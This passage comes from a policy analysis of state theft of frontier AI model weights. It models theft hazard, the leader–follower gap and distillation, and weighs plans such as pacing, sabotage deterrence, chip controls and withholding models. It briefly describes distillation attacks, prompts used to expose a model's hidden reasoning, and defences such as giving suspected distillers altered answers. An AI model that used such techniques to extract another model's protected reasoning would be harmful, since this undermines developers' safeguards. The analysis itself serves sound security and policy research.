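Uncertainty about h makes little difference if the analyst has the average right. An even chance of 1 or 9 per cent gives almost the same answer as a certain 5 per cent. The uncertainty matters more with several thieves, because a leader that is easy for one state to rob is probably easy for the others. If three states share the same hazard, the chance that at least one arrives early is 59 per cent when the hazard is known to be 5 per cent, and 48 per cent when it is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent. An error in the average matters much more. For a single thief, the chance of an early arrival is 6 per cent with a hazard of 1 per cent and 59 per cent with a hazard of 15 per cent.

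The hazard probably would not stay constant. A state that learned a rival had crossed a decisive threshold would assign more people and a larger budget to the theft. The leader would respond by tightening its security, but RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to twelve months, so the response could take longer than the whole lag. The probability of theft depends on the sum of the monthly hazards over the period. Two months at 5 per cent and four at 15 add up to 0.7, which gives the 50 per cent in the table.

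An intruder could also gain access to the leader's servers before the leader crosses the threshold, then take the new model on the day the leader finishes training it. The assumed chance of this in the table is 20 per cent, and the usual hazard applies if it doesn't happen. This case has the lowest mean lag in the table because some arrivals have no delay.

A thief might instead take an earlier model and develop it further. Suppose it steals the leader's best model s months before the leader crosses, and then improves it at a fraction r of the leader's pace. It crosses the threshold

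s × (1/r − 1)

months after the leader. If the theft comes three months early and the follower works at 80 per cent of the leader's pace, it arrives about three weeks after the leader. At half the pace it arrives three months after. So a theft can matter even if the stolen model is below the threshold. Stolen methods have a different effect, because they shorten L itself.

The follower needs time to put a stolen model to use, which helps the leader. If setup takes u months, only thefts before month L − u bring the follower across the threshold early, so P becomes 1 − e^(−h(L − u)). A setup time of two months reduces P from 26 to 18 per cent. Setup might take days for a few cyberattacks, but rebuilding a research programme around the model would take longer.

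The shortage of chips can change the answer most, depending on the threshold. In July 2026, leaked remarks showed DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, telling investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei could supply only 16,000. If a copy of a stolen model needs 16 chips, as in the earlier calculation for a 2-terabyte model, those 16,000 chips could run 1,000 copies. A company with too few chips to train a frontier model may therefore still have enough to use a stolen one.

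Automated research needs more compute. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its research "intern", a system that carries out research tasks under human direction, on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. With the same model, DeepSeek could run at most an eighth as much of this research, even if it stopped everything else. The 26 per cent hardly changes if the threshold is a single damaging cyberattack, but theft alone would not get DeepSeek to a threshold of research on OpenAI's scale.

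### The gap after a theft

The hazard model stops when the follower crosses the threshold, but the leader keeps improving. Take Claude Fable 5's lead of 5 points over Kimi K3 on the Epoch index. Suppose that the follower steals the better model, that the leader gains 15 points a year, and that the follower builds on what it stole at 12 points a year. The gap reopens at 3 points a year, so it takes

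5 / (15 − 12) years = 20 months

to return to 5 points.

This result depends heavily on whether the follower can build on the stolen model. If the follower can only run it, the leader is 5 points ahead again in four months.

A stolen model that speeds up research could raise the follower's rate of progress as well as its level. If the follower's rate rises from 12 to 14 points a year while the leader's stays at 15, the gap takes five years to return. If the follower's rate rises to 15, the gap never returns, and at 18 the follower is 5 points ahead after 20 months. These higher rates are less likely than they look, because the leader has the same model and usually more chips. If the leader goes from 15 to 20 while the follower goes from 12 to 14, the gap returns in ten months.

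Gan's model describes a smoother process, closer to distillation. The follower advances through its own research, at a rate a, and through diffusion, his term for knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it weakens as the follower gets closer. If the leader advances at a rate v, the gap settles at

G* = (v − a) / δ.

If the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower's own research adds 9, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the gap each month (1.2 times the gap per year), the gap settles at 5 points. Gan does not include theft, but his equation can be used to calculate its effect. A theft that sets the gap to zero leaves the follower nothing to learn from the leader, so the gap grows back, reaching half its old size in about seven months and 90 per cent in 23. A single theft has no permanent effect on the gap unless it also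 changes one of the rates. If the stolen model raised the follower's own research from 9 to 12 points a year, for example, the gap would settle at 2.5 points instead of 5.

The same model shows why a lag is a poor guide to how long catching up would take. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, because diffusion fades as the follower closes the gap. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, a share that follows from Gan's assumed figures of six and twelve months rather than from measurement. A successful theft would cut the twelve months to however long the theft took.

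### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes one possible future month by month, including a theft of weights and its effects. A former OpenAI researcher and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 and call it their best guess at the time. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for the main events, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, a Chinese company called DeepCent is about six months behind an American one called OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. It can take the current model or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. It waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. Agent-2 is still below the threshold of outperforming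 the best human programmers, but one month later OpenBrain uses its own copies of Agent-2 to help build a model that crosses it.

A monitoring system detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails, because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. It has stolen algorithmic secrets before, but it can do little with them because it has no notable project of its own. Russia's example is a reasonable objection to the calculation with three equally able states, since few countries would be as likely as China to succeed or as able to use what they stole.

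Dean gives numbers for each side's research speed. The multiplier in the table is the speed of algorithmic progress divided by what it would be without help from AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's research speed is slightly closer to OpenBrain's two months after the theft than it was before. By August DeepCent is two months behind instead of six, but it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. The theft raises DeepCent's capability level and, for a while, its rate of progress, but the scenario projects that this compute disadvantage will then widen the gap.

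These numbers are assumptions in a story, so they aren't evidence that a real theft would go the same way. The story also leaves out the hardest case for an analyst, because OpenBrain discovers the theft at once. Dean expected the US government to find out within about a month, and was slightly more optimistic than the workshop participants, who gave this roughly even odds. The theft is also unsubtle in another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where DeepCent plans to release a fine-tuned Agent-2 under its own name, which would let outsiders test the stolen model.

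### Two opposite errors

An analyst can misjudge the gap in either direction. A hidden theft puts the follower closer to the threshold than its public models suggest. Distillation aimed at well-known benchmarks can make the follower look closer than it is, because its scores rise more than its general ability.

Benchmark scores can also converge for reasons unrelated to copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that from one model to the next, developers' scores improve most in the categories where their previous model was weak. After accounting for that weakness, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a stronger next model. The paper suggests that scores converge because shared tests give all developers similar incentives and further gains get harder near the top, though its data can't establish the cause. If this explanation is right,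 a narrowing gap on shared tests is weak evidence about skills the tests don't cover.

The Stanford AI Index's finding that the gap had effectively closed could have both errors. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports critics' argument that benchmark gains don't show that China has solved its compute and infrastructure problems. The Index also looked at models that outsiders could test, so even a perfect version would have missed a stolen model used in secret.

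The two errors can't be relied on to cancel out, because one concerns the follower's public models and the other concerns a model that no outsider has seen. Suppose public tests suggest that the follower is four months behind when the true figure is eight. An analyst who believes the tests would overrate the follower's own progress and also underrate the risk of theft. At a monthly hazard of 5 per cent, the analyst would calculate an 18 per cent chance of early arrival by theft. The correct figure is 33 per cent, because a follower that needs longer to get there by its own work has more time to steal the weights.

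Overestimating a rival's progress has different consequences from underestimating it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which states can move faster by taking less care over safety. In the model, states compete harder and take more risks when they learn they are close, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. A leader that believes a rival's inflated benchmark score may therefore take unnecessary safety risks, while a leader that misses a theft may move too slowly.

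### Which bounds survive

Even an undetected theft leaves some limits on how capable the follower can be and on what it can do, so some estimates of the gap are still better than others.

A thief can't take a better model than the leader has, so if no developer has built a model that crosses a given threshold, no state can have crossed it simply by stealing one. The leader knows this limit fairly well because it can test its own internal models, but outsiders don't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models, in theory, rivals who see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, which lets a firm build up a lead before anyone responds. Outsiders' estimates of the worst case are therefore limited by what they know about the leaders' unreleased models.

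An analyst can still estimate a rough range. In July 2026 the best Chinese model scored 158 and the best public American one 163. If American internal models were two months ahead of public ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, the best of them would have scored about 165. The Chinese state would then have had a model at about 165 if it had secretly stolen the best American one, and at about 158 if it had stolen nothing. The difference is about six months of progress. The lower figure could be too high if Moonshot tuned its model to the benchmarks, or too low if a Chinese developer had a better unreleased model. The upper figure could also be too low, since American developers sometimes hold back a strong model for longer than two months. Even so, an analyst would have good reason to reject an estimate of 150 or 180.

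This ceiling applies on the day of the theft. Afterwards the follower's chips limit how fast it can improve the stolen model and how many copies it can run. Smuggling and foreign rental make the number of chips uncertain, but only a large error would change the conclusion. If China secretly had twice the computing power that 80,000 Hours assumes, the American advantage would be eight to one instead of sixteen to one.

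An analyst should therefore watch the leader as closely as the follower. The most important date is when the leader first has an internal model past the threshold, because from then on a follower can cross it by stealing that model. The leader's security on that date largely determines h. Government institutes that test models before release are best placed to know the date, and they could also record how well the developer was protecting the weights.

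On the follower's side, chips are the most useful thing to count, especially large groups of them that no known product or training run explains. Analysts should also test the follower's public models on unpublished tasks, which are harder to tune for, and watch for developers that stop publishing their best models. Dean expected Chinese developers to remain fairly open until the theft and then to isolate their staff quickly. Such a change would be weak evidence by itself, since a company might also become secretive because its own research had reached the frontier.

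For some thresholds, what the follower needs besides the model may be easier to observe. Sytsma recommends concentrating on the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, because these may remain scarce after the models have spread. A state that wanted to use a stolen model to make a biological weapon would still need a laboratory, materials and people who could do the work. A cyberattack requires much less, so the analyst has fewer signs to look for and has to rely more on the estimate of h.

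## Which plans depend on knowing the gap?

Several plans for managing advanced AI assume that someone knows how far apart the rivals are. Some require an estimate in months, while others require only information about how many chips each rival has or whether a rival is close to a threshold. A possible theft therefore damages some plans much more than others.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can slow down to make its models safer, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. Anthropic has built this condition into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep a model's risks acceptable, but version 3.0 removed that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection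 and will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's closest rivals are American. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI or Google will therefore usually keep Anthropic from having a clear lead, regardless of what China has stolen.

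Theft matters more if Anthropic pulls well ahead of its American rivals. If it ignores the possibility of theft, it may act on a lead it no longer has. But if it always assumes its weights have been stolen, it will never conclude that it has a clear lead, and so will never adopt the stronger measures that depend on one. One of those measures is security at about SL4, which the policy now only recommends for the industry as a whole. Protecting weights against states makes a lead more certain, so a company that waits for a clear lead before doing so delays something that would help secure it.

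Anthropic also writes that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to guard their weights against one another. This claim is hard to accept for an agreement that includes China, because stealing a partner's weights would be among the cheapest ways to cheat and the hardest to detect.

Anthropic has done more than the policy requires. It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect the weights. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic also mentioned it in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

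In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing the whole industry in three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, then limits agreed among developers in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he describes, so he also wants to extend it. He supports chip restrictions, stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

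In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead provides. He would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have the United States proceed as slowly as it could without losing to China. This fallback needs a very precise estimate of the gap because it deliberately uses up nearly all of the lead, so an undetected theft could cause the United States to lose.

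### Does a slower leader leave less to steal?

Supporters of pacing reply that a follower who depends on the leader slows down with it. ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. It includes distillation, copying methods the leader has proved, and waiting for training data and practice environments to get cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. It concludes that limits on American developers' compute or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

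Gan's equation for the gap between a leader and a follower gives a similar answer. With the leader gaining 15 points a year, the follower's own research adding 9, and diffusion closing a tenth of the gap each month, the gap settled at 5 points. If the leader slows to 12 points a year, it settles at

G* = (12 − 9) / 1.2 = 2.5 points.

The lead halves, but the follower can't overtake the leader unless the leader's pace falls below 9 points a year. To slow down safely, a leader therefore has to know how fast the follower improves through its own research. Public scores don't show this, because they also include gains from copying.

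On these numbers a theft would gain the follower 2.5 points instead of 5, so a slower leader leaves less to steal. But the timing of the delay matters. If a developer postpones training, as Anthropic did, there is no new model to steal yet, whereas a delay after training leaves a finished model on the developer's servers. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable models, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. At a theft hazard of 5 per cent a month, a wait that long would give a thief a 10 to 14 per cent chance of taking the model before its owner had used it for that research, and the thief could start using it immediately.

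The waiting period can still serve its purpose, which is to let people study the model before it helps build another. But a legislator who requires the wait should also require strong security during it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid.

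This plan needs warning, but it doesn't require knowing the gap in months. A project has to be visible for longer than the rival takes to notice it, decide and act. Suppose the rival needs three months. A project that spends a year building a data centre and three months training a model is visible for fifteen months, which leaves a margin of twelve months. But if a thief can put a stolen model to use in two months, on chips it already owns, the rival has too little time to respond even if it hears of the theft on the first day.

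Sabotage also works less well against a stolen model. An attack on a data centre can ruin a training run, but a thief can keep the weights in several places and restart the model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage is still credible against a thief that needs tens of thousands of chips for automated research, because that many chips are hard to hide or replace. It does little to stop a thief that wants to run a few copies for cyberattacks.

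Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the deterrence strategy assumes. Theft strengthens that objection because it leaves few of the usual signs of progress.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to protect weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. But their account of sabotage begins with a state using espionage to learn what its rival is building, and protecting weights can make that espionage harder. SL3, which is meant to stop criminals but not states, may not resolve this conflict, because a state that can get in to look at a project may also be able to copy the model. Near-perfect security would prevent both spying and copying, but a rival that could do neither might be more tempted to attack the data centre.

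### Limiting the chips

Of the plans discussed here, export controls depend least on knowing the gap. They restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. They can't stop anyone from copying a model's weights, but they limit how many copies a thief can run and how fast it can train a successor, even if the theft is never discovered.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this more important than a lead of a few months. He argues that as models take over more work, compute turns into labour in research, the economy and, if necessary, the military. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about nine AI workers for each Chinese one. Other estimates of the compute advantage, such as the one ChinaTalk uses, are as high as sixteen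 to one.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. If three American developers divided the country's compute equally, each would have only three times as much as a pooled Chinese project. A state that stole a model and gave it to one national project could then be closer to each American developer than we would expect from the national totals.

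Chip controls also affect distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's observation that distilling at scale takes substantial compute, and CNAS makes the same case for controls. This holds for the reinforcement learning that follows imitation, but fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes only a few hundred chips. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that chip controls would not show their impact immediately.

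When controls make it harder for a follower state to train its own frontier model, a stolen one becomes more valuable to it, so it has more reason to attempt theft. An analyst who sees the controls working and the public gap widening should therefore raise the estimated theft hazard somewhat.

### Keeping a capability in few hands

Governments could also try to limit the most dangerous capabilities to a few trusted holders, as they have tried with nuclear weapons. In Sytsma's economic model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors want the capability, but the number of holders governments will tolerate stays the same. Enforcement then has to hold back a growing group and may eventually cost more than governments can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody relaxes them.

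A simple calculation shows how much time a control might buy. Suppose the compute needed to reproduce a capability halves every eight months, which is the historical estimate for better training methods. A control that makes the compute k times as expensive then delays an actor by

8 × log₂ k months.

Doubling the cost adds eight months, and raising it tenfold adds about 27. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods. Sytsma says governments can extend the window by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly. Monitoring each would-be user separately costs ten times as much when there are ten times as many users, while the cost of monitoring a few chip makers hardly rises.

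This plan requires governments to know who holds the capability and roughly when the next actor will be able to afford it. Theft can make them wrong about both. A thief pays for an intrusion and some servers instead of a training programme, so it can acquire the capability years before falling training costs would let it. Nobody will have counted the thief as a holder, and it may pass the weights on. A control on training costs would not delay those recipients. Each legitimate holder is another place to steal the weights from, so allowing more holders raises the risk of theft even if all of them are trustworthy.

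### What the remedies do to the estimate

Stronger security at the leading developers reduces what a follower gains by making theft less likely, but it helps outsiders estimate that gain only if someone independent confirms that the security works. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could confirm this, though their main task would be to check safety practices. Six weeks is also a short time to improve security, since RAND allows six to twelve months for a company to reach SL3.

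Developers can counter distillation by hiding a model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or giving suspected distillers altered answers. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent after it strengthened its defences. Altered answers could do more damage than missing ones, because a distiller that doesn't notice them will train on subtly worse data. But distillers already check the quality of what they receive, and a developer that misidentified an honest customer would give that customer bad answers. None of these methods makes the gap much harder to measure. If they succeed, the distilled model does worse on tests, and outsiders can see that once its developer releases it.

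RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or its results much worse. The available numbers support this. If defences made the data Anthropic reported in February ten times as expensive, distillers would pay $15 million to $40 million, based on the list price assumed earlier, which is still far less than a large training run costs. IAPS likewise thinks detection without credible penalties won't change behaviour, since the companies presumably knew they were breaking the rules.

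In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House described the campaigns as deliberate and "industrial-scale". According to CNAS, the government promised in it to share information with American developers and hold the foreign companies accountable. Sharing information should directly improve the estimate, because each developer sees only the requests that reach its own systems. Toner prefers measures like this, which also help against other threats, to ones that help only against distillation.

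The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would go further. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, it would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that systematically copy American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, and it was still a proposal when CNAS described it in June. Although its title refers to theft, the bill is mainly a response to distillation. Maldonado warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking, which also involves collecting many answers from a model. That would make the gap harder to estimate, since outsiders measure it through independent benchmarking.

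Existing law gives the government fewer clear powers against distillation than the word "theft" implies. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department does not treat API access to a model as an item subject to export control. Blacklisting a company might therefore not stop American providers from answering its requests. A 2022 law requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly took part in significant theft of trade secrets, but IAPS concedes that applying it to distillation would be novel. LawAI doubts that trade-secret law reaches mass distillation, because the distiller mostly gets the kind of output any customer could get. It says the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there is no evidence they can. OpenAI's account of the campaign it found in July 2026, which used prompts to expose hidden reasoning, may weaken that claim.

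Mandatory reporting would do the most to improve the estimate of theft. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that come close to what is needed. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally. To improve the estimate, either law would have to count the theft of weights as an incident even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

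A duty to report would help reveal thefts that a company detects and would rather keep quiet about, but not those it misses. Confidential reports would improve officials' estimates but not the public's. Toner argues that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that governments and the public need to understand the risks. A brief public notice that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights would reveal no technical secrets, though it could show the thief that the owner had noticed.

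### Holding models back

A developer can deprive distillers of a teacher by not releasing its best model. Suppose it keeps each model internal for h months and a follower that distils the public models is 6.5 months behind them. The follower is then h + 6.5 months behind the internal frontier. If it could manage a lag of 14 months by its own efforts, at the top of ChinaTalk's range, its lag is

L = min(h + 6.5, 14).

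A theft would let the follower make up all of L at once. The table uses a theft hazard of 5 per cent a month. Its last two columns assume that the leader has just crossed a threshold with an internal model.

| Months each model stays internal | Gap between public models, in months | Lag behind the internal frontier, in months | Chance that theft brings the follower across early | Mean time until the follower crosses, in months |
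|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 35% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 44% | 8.7 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 14 | 50% | 10.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | 50% | 10.1 |

Holding models back helps the leader on average. Increasing the delay from two months to seven and a half adds about three months to the mean time before the follower crosses the threshold, even after allowing for theft. But the longer delay also makes a successful theft more likely and increases the resulting jump from 10 points on the Epoch index to about 16. Extending the delay beyond seven and a half months doesn't help further, because by then the follower no longer gains anything by distilling.

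The public gap becomes misleading at the same time. It stays at 6.5 months while the real lag grows from 8.5 to 14 months. If the leader holds each model for a year, the public gap falls to two months. Someone who watched only public models would then conclude that the follower had nearly caught up, when its real lag was at its maximum.

The model treats distillation and the follower's own research as alternatives, although real developers combine them. It also overstates what withholding achieves, because a follower could still learn from publications and former employees. Withholding might also reduce the monthly hazard of theft, since a model that never serves customers sits on fewer machines and its owner can limit outgoing data more tightly. That hazard would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 3 to keep the chance of early arrival at 35 per cent while the lag grows to 14 months. A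 developer that withholds a model without improving its security therefore accepts a higher risk of theft in exchange for less distillation.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the benefit may be brief for a single skill. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. By September an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools.

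A developer can give outsiders a better estimate of the gap without releasing its internal model by publishing the model's test scores, which give distillers nothing to train on. Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover some internal models, but Williams and Freund say the reports appear only every three to six months, and in six months the frontier moves about 7 points. But publishing scores also lets thieves know when a model is worth stealing. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from internal use. If these included capability scores, officials could know how large a jump a theft would allow without the scores becoming public.
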